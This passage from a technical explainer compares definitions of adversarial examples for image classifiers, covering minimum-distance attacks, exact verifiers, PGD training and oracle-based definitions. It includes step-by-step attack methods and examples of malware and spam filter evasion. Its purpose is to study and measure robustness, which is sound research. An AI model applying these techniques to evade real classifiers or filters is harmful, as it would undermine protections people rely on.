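| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

For ImageNet, the first column is an untargeted attack and the third is an attack targeting the network's least likely label. The 1.76 for digits is about half the 3.47 in the earlier comparison of objectives, although both are averages for f₆ with random targets. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the figures in that earlier comparison are useful only for comparing objectives.

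Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks did for every norm and dataset, but their results contain an exception. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, an older attack that takes repeated small gradient steps needed an average change of 0.0078 for the easiest target, while theirs needed 0.0092.

The best-known result concerns defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on another network's softened probabilities and had reportedly cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images, and the average L2 distance on digits rose only from 1.76 without the defence to 2.2 with it. The increase was small because distillation had mostly made the logits about 100 times larger, which stopped older attacks by reducing the gradients they followed to zero.

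Replacing f₆ with max(g, −κ) lets the loss keep falling until the target class's score leads every other class's by κ. For two digit-recognition networks trained on separate halves of the data, the share of adversarial examples that fooled both rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20.

Carlini and Wagner used the L0, L2 and L∞ norms because earlier papers had, and the choice had little to do with what people can see. They note that no distance metric is "a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". Some of their minimal changes to digits are visible, such as the one that makes the network classify a 7 as a 6.

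### Upper and lower bounds

Like the distances from 2013, those that Carlini and Wagner found are upper bounds on the true minimum ρ(x), because if a perturbation r changes the label, then ρ(x) ≤ ‖r‖. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses adversarial examples to get such bounds. A failed attack gives no bound, but when older attacks often failed on distilled networks, people took this as evidence that the boundary was far away.

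A lower bound requires a proof that the network gives the same label to every image within some distance of x. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) calls such a distance a certified lower bound, and the largest safe distance the local robustness bound. That largest distance equals ρ(x) when the network labels x correctly. One way to get a lower bound is to divide the margin by a Lipschitz constant for the gap between logits. Another is interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes the range of every later number in the network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes it as requiring the least computation of such methods. It tends to underestimate the safe distance because it ignores how the numbers inside a network vary together.

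A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is, while a weak proof makes it look less robust. Finding ρ(x) exactly requires a method called a complete verifier.

### True minima on a small network

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a complete verifier, Reluplex, to measure how far the Carlini–Wagner attack's results are from the true minimum. Their digit network had 24 hidden units in each layer, fewer than 100 in total, and was 97% accurate. Reluplex translates the network and a limit on the distance from the original image into linear equations, plus the condition that each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through. It then either finds an image within the limit that the network gives the target label or proves that none exists.

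Binary search turns these yes-or-no answers into a distance. The search starts with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit equal to the distance the attack achieved. Each answer moves one limit, until the two are less than 0.001 apart. With an upper limit of 0.042 at the start, this takes about six questions, but each can be very slow to answer.

They took ten digits and tried all nine wrong labels for each, making 90 cases. Under L∞, Reluplex finished 38 of them. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042, the true minimum averaged 0.038, and the average improvement per case was 11.6%. Under L1, Reluplex finished only 6, because measuring that distance adds another ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

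The 38 cases that the verifier finished were mostly ones in which an adversarial example was close. The attack's average distance was 0.063 over all 90 cases, so it must have been about 0.078 in the 52 that did not finish, and the attack's error on those 52 is unknown. Each minimum is also for one particular target label. To get ρ(x) for an image, the verifier would have to cover all nine target labels.

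The average gap was 11.6%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's result. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled at a worse local minimum. If they first moved the image a little towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it. Random first steps did not help much, which suggests that restarting from random points would be of limited help. The misses also tended to cluster. For one image of a 9, the verifier improved on the attack by 21% to 47%, depending on the target.

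They then examined adversarial training, a defence that trains the network on adversarial examples computed during training. Reluplex finished 35 cases on both the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one:

| Network | Attack's average L∞ distance | True minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.18 | 0.165 |

The true minimum became about 4.2 times longer. This is much stronger evidence than a failed attack, because it shows that the defence didn't just hide the nearby examples, as distillation had done. The attack's relative error was about the same on both networks, so here the attack alone would have given the right impression.

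In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training shortened the minimum distance, by an average of 12.8%. A defence can therefore increase the average distance while moving the boundary closer to some images.

Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in 2023, this time for the untargeted distance ρ(x). They used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nine small networks per dataset, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each image, they took the shortest distance found by six attacks and random noise and compared it with the distance from an exact solver, MIPVerify. The attacks' distances were on average 4.1% too long for MNIST and 2.2% for CIFAR-10. For 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, the error was less than one brightness step.

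A straight line fitted to the attacks' distances also explained more than 99% of the variation in the true minimum distances, so a simple correction could remove most of the remaining error. A faster version of the attacks was almost as accurate and took about 8 hours on an ordinary desktop computer. The main experiment, which included the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours.

The solver failed to prove an optimum for 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, and Marro and Lombardi left these out. If these were also the hardest images for the attacks, the averages are too favourable. The figures also may not carry over to modern networks, because the networks tested were weak. Those with ordinary training labelled only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

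### Minimum-distance attacks since then

Newer attacks often drop the constant c. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, as *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it, keeps a limit on the size of the perturbation. It alternates between following the gradient of the loss towards a wrong label and lowering the limit while the image remains adversarial. The limit starts at infinity, so the attack first crosses the boundary and then moves back towards the original image. The attack therefore avoids running a whole optimisation for each value of c.

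No exact solver can check such attacks on large networks, so researchers compare them with each other. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For each image, they used the shortest perturbation any attack found as the reference. An attack scores 100% if it matches this length on every image, and its score falls as its perturbations get longer.

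No attack reached 100% on average. The best L2 attack on CIFAR-10, DDN, scored 92.9%, and the best L0 attack, σ-zero, scored 98.4%. The Carlini–Wagner attack's score depended heavily on the implementation. On one adversarially trained network, the CleverHans version scored 95.2% and the TorchAttacks version scored 44.8%. Part of the shortfall comes from the limit on passes. Most versions of the attack normally take 10,000 steps for each value of c, but Cinà and colleagues fit the whole search into 2,000 passes. Even so, a published "Carlini–Wagner distance" is hard to interpret without knowing the code and settings used to compute it.

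Combining attacks gives better results than relying on one. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that divide up to 12,000 passes per image among several minimum-distance attacks. They chose the division using 17 defended networks and tested it on 13 others. On a scale like AttackBench's, the ensembles scored 98.4% to 99.95% under L2 and 99.1% to 99.9% under L∞ in those tests.

The reference for these percentages is the best result from the same pool of attacks with a larger allowance. That result is only an upper bound on ρ(x), so the percentages do not measure the distance from ρ(x). If every attack in the pool misses the same nearby image, the ensemble can still score 100%. The evidence that attacks get within a few percent of the true minimum still comes from networks small enough to solve exactly.

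### What exact verifiers can handle

Complete verifiers have improved much since Reluplex struggled with fewer than 100 hidden units. *SoK* (2020) reports that they could handle networks with up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers, even ones not trained to be easy to verify. That covered large networks for MNIST but only small ones for CIFAR-10. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still described a choice between complete verifiers, which take exponential time, and incomplete ones, which are too imprecise to prove much about deep networks.

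Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound. The verifier quickly computes a lower bound, over all allowed perturbations, on the correct label's logit minus each of the others. If all these bounds are positive, no allowed perturbation changes the label. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem in two, for example by whether a particular ReLU is on or off, and bounds each half separately. Each half is easier to bound precisely but may need splitting again, so the number of pieces can double with each round.

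Questions are hardest when the budget is close to ρ(x). When the budget is much smaller, a rough bound is enough to prove safety, and when it is much larger, an attack quickly finds a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses this to build difficult tests. For each image, its procedure adjusts the budget by a form of binary search until the verifier can no longer settle the question without splitting. A verifier's success rate on these problems is therefore not its success rate at an arbitrary budget.

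*FocusBranch* (November 2026) shows how far the upper and lower bounds now meet under L0. Counting pixels poses a special difficulty, because a 784-pixel image has about 300 trillion different sets of six pixels. The tests used 100 correctly classified images and skipped those for which an adversarial example within the budget was already known. For a network of 512 neurons, this divides the images as follows:

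| Pixels that may change | Known adversarial example | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 70 | 2 |
| 5 | 43 | 52 | 5 |
| 6 | 54 | 29 | 17 |

At three pixels, attacks and proofs together determine whether each image is safe, and a proof takes 0.3 seconds on average. At six pixels, 17 of the 100 images remain undecided. An image that is safe at five pixels and has a known adversarial example at six has a minimal distance of exactly 6. The older verifier in the comparison proved only 13 images safe at six pixels and took almost five times as long on average. On a network of 1,024 neurons, *FocusBranch* proved 87 of 88 candidates safe at four pixels. These networks are small by the standards of current image recognition.

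Even a complete proof may not apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Verifiers usually model the network with exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploited this by adding small detectors of rounding errors to a digit network, so that it works normally at one numerical precision and fails at another. Its accuracy was 98.11% in one setting and 0.11% in the other, and state-of-the-art verifiers did not cover all of these behaviours. The network was deliberately sabotaged, so the result does not suggest that ordinary networks fail this way. But a proved lower bound on ρ(x) for the mathematical function holds for the running program only if the proof also accounts for the program's arithmetic.

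## Any misclassified input within a fixed distance

The rival definition is the working one from the first section. It sets a budget ε in advance and accepts every x + r for which

‖r‖ ≤ ε and f(x + r) ≠ y

where y is the recorded true label of x. The changed image need not be the nearest one that the model gets wrong. An image may also have no adversarial examples at all, whereas the nearest-image problem almost always has a solution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines adversarial examples this way and treats the norm and the budget as part of the specification.

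### Origins in spam and malware

Computer security researchers used both forms before anyone applied them to deep networks. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied the minimum-cost form, in which a spammer starts with the email that would sell the most and looks for the lowest-cost change that gets it past a filter. Each feature has its own weight in the cost, so removing the product's name adds more than removing most other words. If every weight is 1, the cost is the L1 distance and the minimum cost is ρ(x) in that norm.

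Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, fixed the distance instead. If g is a score that is positive for malicious files, their attacker solves

minimise g(x + r) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ d_max

They argued that a file that barely crosses the boundary is a weak attack, because the defender can stop it by moving the threshold slightly. A better attacker uses the whole budget to make the classifier confidently wrong. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) notes that such examples also transfer better to other models.

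Biggio and colleagues tested this on PDF files. Their attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since deleting an object can break the file. d_max was the maximum number of additions. With 5 to 10 added keywords, malicious files almost always got past a linear classifier. The change doesn't need to be hard to notice in this setting, because the distance measures the attacker's effort. Invisibility became a requirement only with images.

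Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, call the fixed-distance definition more general because it also covers successful attacks that are not minimal. That is true only if the nearest misclassified input lies within the fixed distance ε. If it lies farther away, it counts as an adversarial example under the minimum-distance definition but not under the fixed-distance one.

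### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the fixed budget the basis of training. They look for network parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + r, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst allowed change to each image. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the network so that even the worst change does little harm. In practice, the training algorithm attacks each image, then updates θ as if the attacked image were the training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this for continuously differentiable losses and exact maxima. Training ReLU networks this way meets neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily, except in very small networks, which learned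 only to give every image the same label.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual method for the inner maximum is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate.) Under L∞ it works as follows:

1. Start from a random image within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of the current image, using the true label y.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
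4. Project: return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a pixel has value 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and α is 0.01. If it starts at 0.515 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 0.525 and then to 0.535, which the projection cuts back to 0.530. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

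x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ loss(x_t, y)) )

Mądry and colleagues write the gradient at x instead of x_t. Taken literally, this would repeat the same direction at every step. Zhao gives the version above. The algorithm of Biggio and colleagues already alternated a gradient step with a projection. The fast gradient sign method is a single step of size ε from x.

PGD does not stop when the label changes, and it can miss an adversarial example that exists. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8/255 shows how much the result depends on the attack:

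| Attack within 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row, so its robust accuracy is at most 45.8%. To see whether more searching would help, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five digits and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

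### How the two definitions fit together

If a model classifies x correctly, an adversarial example exists within distance ε when ρ(x) < ε, and none exists when ρ(x) > ε. When the two are equal, one may or may not exist. Suppose a classifier labels a single pixel "light" from 0.5 upwards and "dark" below. For a pixel of 0.7, the minimal distance is 0.2, but moving it by exactly 0.2 gives 0.5, which is still "light", so an adversarial example exists only if ε is above 0.2. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem in its method by letting a tie count as either label.

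Some papers write ‖r‖ < ε instead of ‖r‖ ≤ ε. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) warns that the two versions can behave quite differently in proofs. They also differ for ordinary image files, whose L∞ distances are whole multiples of 1/255. With ε = 8/255, the first allows a change of up to seven brightness steps and the second allows eight.

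With ties settled, robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which ρ(x) > ε. Here are the minimal distances of five images for two invented models:

| Image | ρ(x), model A | ρ(x), model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.15 (misread) | 0.30 |

Model A gets image 5 wrong before anyone changes it. These distances give the following robust accuracies:

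| Budget ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 60% |

The models tie at 0.05, but A is better at 0.03 and B is far better at 0.10.

### Why fix a budget?

Fixing the distance gives everyone the same test and keeps the computation needed for adversarial training manageable. Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10, while a minimum-distance search must continue until it has found the decision boundary and moved back along it.

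This definition also makes it possible to prove robustness. If a network misclassifies x + r, some other label is at least as probable as the correct label y, so y has a probability of at most 50% and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A worst-case loss below 0.69 therefore rules out every allowed attack on that image. If the worst-case loss averages 0.069 over all images, attacks can succeed on at most 10% of them. In this sense, Mądry and colleagues say that a small adversarial loss gives a "guarantee". But the proof requires the true maximum loss, and PGD finds only a lower bound.

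Proofs that give lower bounds on ρ(x), often called certificates, close that gap for a single image. Over a whole test set, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound. According to *Get Global Guarantees*, the two bounds are often far apart, and few models make real progress on both.

### The objection that ε is a convention

The obvious weakness of this definition is that it depends on the choice of ε. Bastani and colleagues wanted changes too small to affect how people classify an image, and called an L∞ limit "an established condition" for this. They used 20/255, or 0.078, for handwritten digits. A year later Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for the same digits, almost four times as much. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that the choice of ε and norm can heavily bias comparisons between models,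 as it does in the five-image example. A network can also be tuned to a particular ε. The accuracy of the digit network trained at 0.3 drops sharply just beyond 0.3.

Some budgets are plainly too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey. The classifier gives that grey picture a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. An earlier paper had reported 70% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but it had tested only the one-step attack.

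The usual reply is to report robust accuracy at every budget. Scionis and colleagues call the result the robustness–perturbation curve, and a standard benchmark gives one point on it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that a minimum-distance attack gives the whole curve, because one can sort the images by the distance the attack finds and count how many lie beyond each ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gets the same curve from fixed-budget attacks by running a binary search on ε for each image. The curve should extend until accuracy reaches zero, since an attack that fails even with no limit on distance is faulty.

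The area under the curve also gives a summary that does not depend on ε. It equals the average minimal distance, counting images misclassified without any perturbation as zero, and is 0.052 for model A and 0.13 for model B. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) recommends a similar average because it doesn't require choosing a perturbation budget. But B's higher average hides the two images that it misclassifies after very small perturbations, so an attacker limited to 0.03 would still do better against B.

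The reply works for measurement, where the fixed-budget definition becomes a way to display ρ(x), but training and certificates still require a choice of ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* recommends that researchers justify that choice from the data and the application, and acknowledges that full curves take a lot of computation for large models and datasets.

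### Which label must the new one differ from?

The fixed-budget definition compares the model's label for the perturbed input with the recorded true label, y, while the alternative mentioned earlier compares it with the model's label for the original input, f(x). In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call the comparison with f(x) "prediction change". They call the comparison with y "corrupted instance", because the task is to recover the original's label from a corrupted copy. The two conditions differ only when the model already misclassifies x, since otherwise f(x) = y.

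Model A's image 5 is such an input. No change within a budget of 0.10 alters the model's answer, so the image counts as robust under the prediction-change definition. Under the corrupted-instance definition, it is its own adversarial example, with r = 0, at every budget. *Get Global Guarantees* requires f(x) = y before anything can count as an adversarial example. Image 5 therefore has none, but it isn't robust either, because the paper's condition for robustness also requires a correct answer. This requirement settles how to score the image, but not the earlier question of whether it is an adversarial example of some correctly classified neighbour.

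The choice between the true label and the model's own answer as the reference affects published figures. Bastani and colleagues use the model's own answer when they measure "adversarial frequency", the share of inputs with ρ(x) ≤ ε. At ε = 0.05 this is 20% for model A and 40% for model B, although their robust accuracies are equal. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the probability of a prediction change be small. In the extreme case, a program that calls every digit a 3 gets a perfect score under this definition because its answer never changes, although its robust accuracy is about 10%. Prediction change is still useful for unlabelled pictures, but it should be reported with ordinary accuracy.

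### One input, a distribution or every input

An input is locally robust if no change within ε alters the label the model gives it. Distribution-wide robustness is the probability that an input drawn from the data is locally robust. Robust accuracy on a test set estimates this probability, but also requires the model's answer to be correct. A stricter notion, often called global robustness, requires local robustness at every possible input with the same ε.

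*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) illustrates the difference between local and global robustness with a small classifier trained on five numbers: 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class, and 0.7 and 1.0 in the other. Its boundary is at about 0.695. With ε = 0.1, it is locally robust at 0.4 but not at 0.7, and its robust accuracy on the five numbers is 80%. It is not globally robust for any positive ε, because there are always two numbers closer together than ε on opposite sides of the boundary. The same is true of any classifier that uses more than one label and accepts every image in the pixel box, because the label must switch somewhere as one image gradually changes into another with a different label.

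Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile, but their argument rules out only a uniform guarantee over all inputs, not certificates for individual inputs. Their formula requires a single ε that works for every input. The definition they quote requires only a constant prediction "within some set around" each input, and that set may shrink near the boundary. The two requirements differ as uniform continuity differs from continuity. For example, their classifier can be certified at the input 0.7, with a radius of about 0.005. A uniform guarantee may also be possible if it covers only inputs that occur in practice and the classes are far enough apart.

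*Get Global Guarantees* proposes a different distribution-wide measure, "tower robustness", which is the probability that the model correctly labels a random point within ε of an input drawn from the data. The paper argues that robust accuracy is so strict, because it excludes every adversarial example, that scores stay low and are uninformative about a new input. Tower robustness is never lower than robust accuracy and can be much higher. In the earlier 784-pixel example, random noise barely changes the image's score, so at a budget of 0.1 the image would get practically 100% on tower robustness and zero on robust accuracy. Tower robustness therefore suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but not attacks, because an attacker does not choose the perturbation at random.

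## Definitions that name the true label

Neither the nearest-image definition nor the fixed-budget one refers to the true label of x + r. If a perturbation really turns a 4 into a 9 and the model answers "9", that correct answer counts as a successful attack under both definitions. Since 2016, several papers have argued that a definition is incomplete unless it includes the oracle, whose label for x is written O(x).

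The simplest fix is to add the condition O(x + r) = O(x), where O is the oracle that assigns true labels. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) adopts this condition and lists the consequences. A model that always agrees with the oracle has no adversarial perturbations. A perturbation is never adversarial if it changes the true label or moves the input outside the set the model is meant to label.

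The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the oracle an extra label for nonsensical inputs and requires x and x + r to belong to the same meaningful class. It also notes that a perturbed photograph is no longer a photograph. The oracle must therefore label images that no camera would produce, and ordinary test sets lack those labels.

### Distance in the oracle's own features

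The 2016 framework of Wang and colleagues changes the measure of distance as well. They split the oracle into two steps. The first, written φ here, extracts the features that matter for the task, and the second makes a simple decision from them. An adversarial example for x is then an input x + r that satisfies

f(x + r) ≠ f(x), O(x + r) = O(x) and d(φ(x), φ(x + r)) < b

where d is a distance between lists of features and b is a small bound. A person deciding whether a digit is a 0 ignores specks in the background, so φ drops them, and two images that differ only in those specks are at distance zero. A spammer can likewise add words in a font too small to read. The filter receives a very different email, but the reader's version has not moved at all.

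Wang and colleagues use malicious PDF files to answer the objection that nobody can write down φ for human vision, and that anyone who could would hardly need a learned classifier. A sandbox can open each file in a virtual machine and record what it does, such as which network calls it makes. The sandbox works as an oracle but is too slow for routine use, so a faster learned classifier is still worth having. One attack used such a sandbox to confirm that its altered files were still malicious, and it got past two leading classifiers every time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' reliance on superficial features, such as whether the file has a long comment section.

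They generalise this into a theorem: a single feature that the oracle ignores is enough to make a model vulnerable, however accurate it is. An attacker can change that feature as much as necessary without moving in the oracle's space. (The feature must of course have enough influence to change the model's answer.)

Because their definition compares f(x + r) with f(x), it still counts a change from a wrong answer to the right one.

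### Is almost-everywhere continuity enough?

Most earlier papers left out the condition O(x + r) = O(x). According to Wang and colleagues, those papers assumed, without saying so, that the oracle is continuous almost everywhere. For a function that outputs labels, this means that for every x outside a set with probability zero, the label stays the same within some distance of x. Wang and colleagues infer that two inputs less than b apart have the same true label with probability 1, which would make the condition redundant.

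The inference fails even for a single pixel. Suppose the oracle labels a pixel "light" if its value is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The oracle is continuous everywhere except at 0.5, and a pixel of value x keeps its label if it changes by less than |x − 0.5|. Suppose also that b is 0.1. If we pick x at random between 0 and 1, and then a second value at random within 0.1 of x, the two labels differ 5% of the time. But an attacker who can choose the second value can change the true label for 20% of starting pixels. Almost-everywhere continuity gives each typical input its own safe radius, but those radii shrink to zero near the boundary. A fixed b requires one safe radius for all inputs, which is a stronger condition in the same way that uniform continuity is stronger than continuity.

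The assumption is also too weak to distinguish people from vulnerable models. Wang and colleagues note that deep networks are continuous almost everywhere too. If that property guaranteed a fixed safe radius for the oracle, it would guarantee one for the network, and nearby images with different labels would practically never occur.

The earlier papers depend on label preservation, which means there is one budget within which the true label stays the same around every input in use. This can hold if the classes are far enough apart. For example, if pixel values between 0.4 and 0.6 never occur in the data, any budget below 0.1 preserves every label.

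The same slip affects another of their conclusions, that a model continuous almost everywhere is either robust at practically every input or robust at none. Suppose a model uses the same single pixel as the oracle but switches labels at 0.6 instead of 0.5. Among random pairs of pixel values less than 0.1 apart with the same true label, the model gives both the same answer about 94% of the time, not the 0% or 100% that the conclusion implies. The slip does not affect the theorem about ignored features, because a change that the oracle ignores does not change the true label, however large it is.

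*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) defines attacks without a safe radius. It calls an attack "consistent" if the model's answer changes while the score that determines the true label stays exactly the same. If that score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the perturbation r must leave the sum unchanged, so the true label stays the same however large r is. A drawback is that the definition excludes perturbations that shift the true score slightly without changing the true label.

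### Three labels to compare with

Diochnos and colleagues organise the definitions by the label each one compares with f(x + r). Prediction change uses f(x) and corrupted instance uses O(x), both covered in the previous section. Their third definition, error region, uses O(x + r), so x + r counts as adversarial if the model mislabels it.

A small example separates the three. Suppose a message is junk if it contains both a link and a price, but a filter flags every message with a link. Someone starts with a message that contains both, which the filter correctly flags, and removes one item:

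| Change | Truth | Filter's answer | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | junk | junk | no | no | no |
| Remove the link | not junk | not junk | yes | yes | no |
| Remove the price | not junk | junk | no | no | yes |

The first two definitions count the filter's correct answer as a failure and miss its real mistake. (They agree with each other here because the filter starts out right.)

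The three definitions agree if the model is right about x and nearby inputs have the same true label as x. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions hold in some natural settings, such as images that look alike to people, but prefer the error-region definition as the default because it guarantees a real mistake. The error-region definition also gives a perfect model infinite robustness, while the other two give it finite robustness. Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stricter definition, which requires the model's answer to differ from both O(x) and O(x + r). Neither change to the junk message would count under this definition.

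They measured how far the definitions diverge on monotone conjunctions, rules like the one for junk mail that are true when every item on a list is present. Inputs are strings of n random bits, distance is the number of flipped bits, and robustness is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose the model's rule lists k bits and the true rule lists m. The prediction-change robustness is exactly

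k/2 + 2^(−k)

because on average half of the k bits are 0, and an attacker must flip all of these to make the rule true. If all k bits are already 1, which happens with probability 2^(−k), one flip is enough to make it false. Corrupted-instance robustness lies between k/4 and k + ½, so it also grows with the length of the model's rule. Error-region robustness depends on the shorter of the two rules. Unless they are identical, it lies between min(k, m)/16 and min(k, m) + 1.

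The gap was large in their experiments with 100 bits. One standard learning algorithm starts with a rule that lists all 100 bits and removes a bit whenever a positive example shows that it is unnecessary. If the true rule lists 20 bits, only about one random input in a million is positive. The algorithm almost never receives one, so it keeps the full list. The resulting model has a prediction-change robustness of about 50 flips. But an attacker can make the true answer positive while the model still predicts negative by setting just the 20 relevant bits to 1, which takes about 10 flips. The model therefore appears five times as robust under prediction change as under the error-region definition.

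This mechanism suggests why robust learning can be hard under the error-region definition. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) proved that if the number of bits an attacker may flip grows faster than log n, no learner can robustly learn monotone conjunctions from a polynomial number of examples, although they are easy to learn in the ordinary sense. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls the error-region condition "exact-in-the-ball" and notes that it has been studied much less than the usual "constant-in-the-ball" condition, in which the model must be right about x and give the same answer at nearby points.

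Diochnos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier and every task whose inputs are n random bits. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits out of 10,000, can raise its error to 50%. They point out that this result, like other provable bounds of its kind, does not cover the distribution of real images.

### When the truth changes and the model does not

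Removing the price from the junk message changed the truth while the filter's answer stayed the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied such failures for images. They start from an x that the model labels correctly and define two kinds of adversarial example within a budget ε:

| | Model's label | True label |
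|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity example | changes | assumed to stay the same |
| Invariance example | stays the same | changes to another real class |

Requiring the perturbed image to belong to a real class excludes perturbations that turn it into nonsense. The budget matters too, because without it an attacker could replace a digit with any ordinary picture of another digit that the model misreads.

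If every perturbation within ε preserves the true label, invariance examples, where the true label changes but the model's prediction doesn't, exist only beyond ε. With a larger ε, training can teach a model to keep the original label on them. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but excessively robust models still classify it as a 3. People shown such altered digits gave many of them a new label.

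A model can therefore have excellent robust accuracy for the wrong reason, as in this toy task adapted from Tramèr and colleagues. Each input includes two numbers. The first is ½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1 and, in the tidied data used for training and testing, has the same sign as the first 99% of the time. A model that uses only the second number has 99% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.99, because no allowed change can flip that number's sign. But changing the first number by 0.6 flips the true label, so an attacker can make the model wrong on every input. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a similar case in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, where the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8, even after L∞ changes of 0.4. It is presumably a poor clue for digits in general.

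They propose training on data in which the features that should not matter vary. If the second number is random, the model has to use the first. On digits, training with small rotations and shifts made models agree with people more often on the altered images, but models trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

### Lemma 4: why a perfect distance is as hard as the task

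Tramèr and colleagues trace both kinds of failure to a mismatch between distance and true labels. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every x, each input with the same true label is closer to x than any input with a different one. Euclidean (L2) distance is not aligned on Goodfellow's digits, where a noisy 4 was 4.8 from the original and a 9 was 2.83 away. Nor is it aligned on photographs, where Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise with the same L2 norm left the bird plainly visible.

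No single budget handles Goodfellow's three images well. A budget below 2.83 does not prevent the model from misclassifying the noisy 4. A budget of 4.8 covers the noisy 4, but also requires the model to classify the 9 as a 4.

Their Lemma 4, proved in both directions, states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

First, suppose someone has an aligned distance for digits. Take one correctly labelled image of each digit, ten in all, and give any new image the label of the closest one. If the new image is a 7, the stored 7 has the same true label and the other nine do not, so alignment guarantees that the stored 7 is the closest. This nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake. (The published proof takes a detour through limits of sequences and claims a strict inequality between two limits that could in fact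 be equal, but the argument does not need that step.)

For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Every image of the same class is then closer to a given image than every image of another class, so this distance is aligned.

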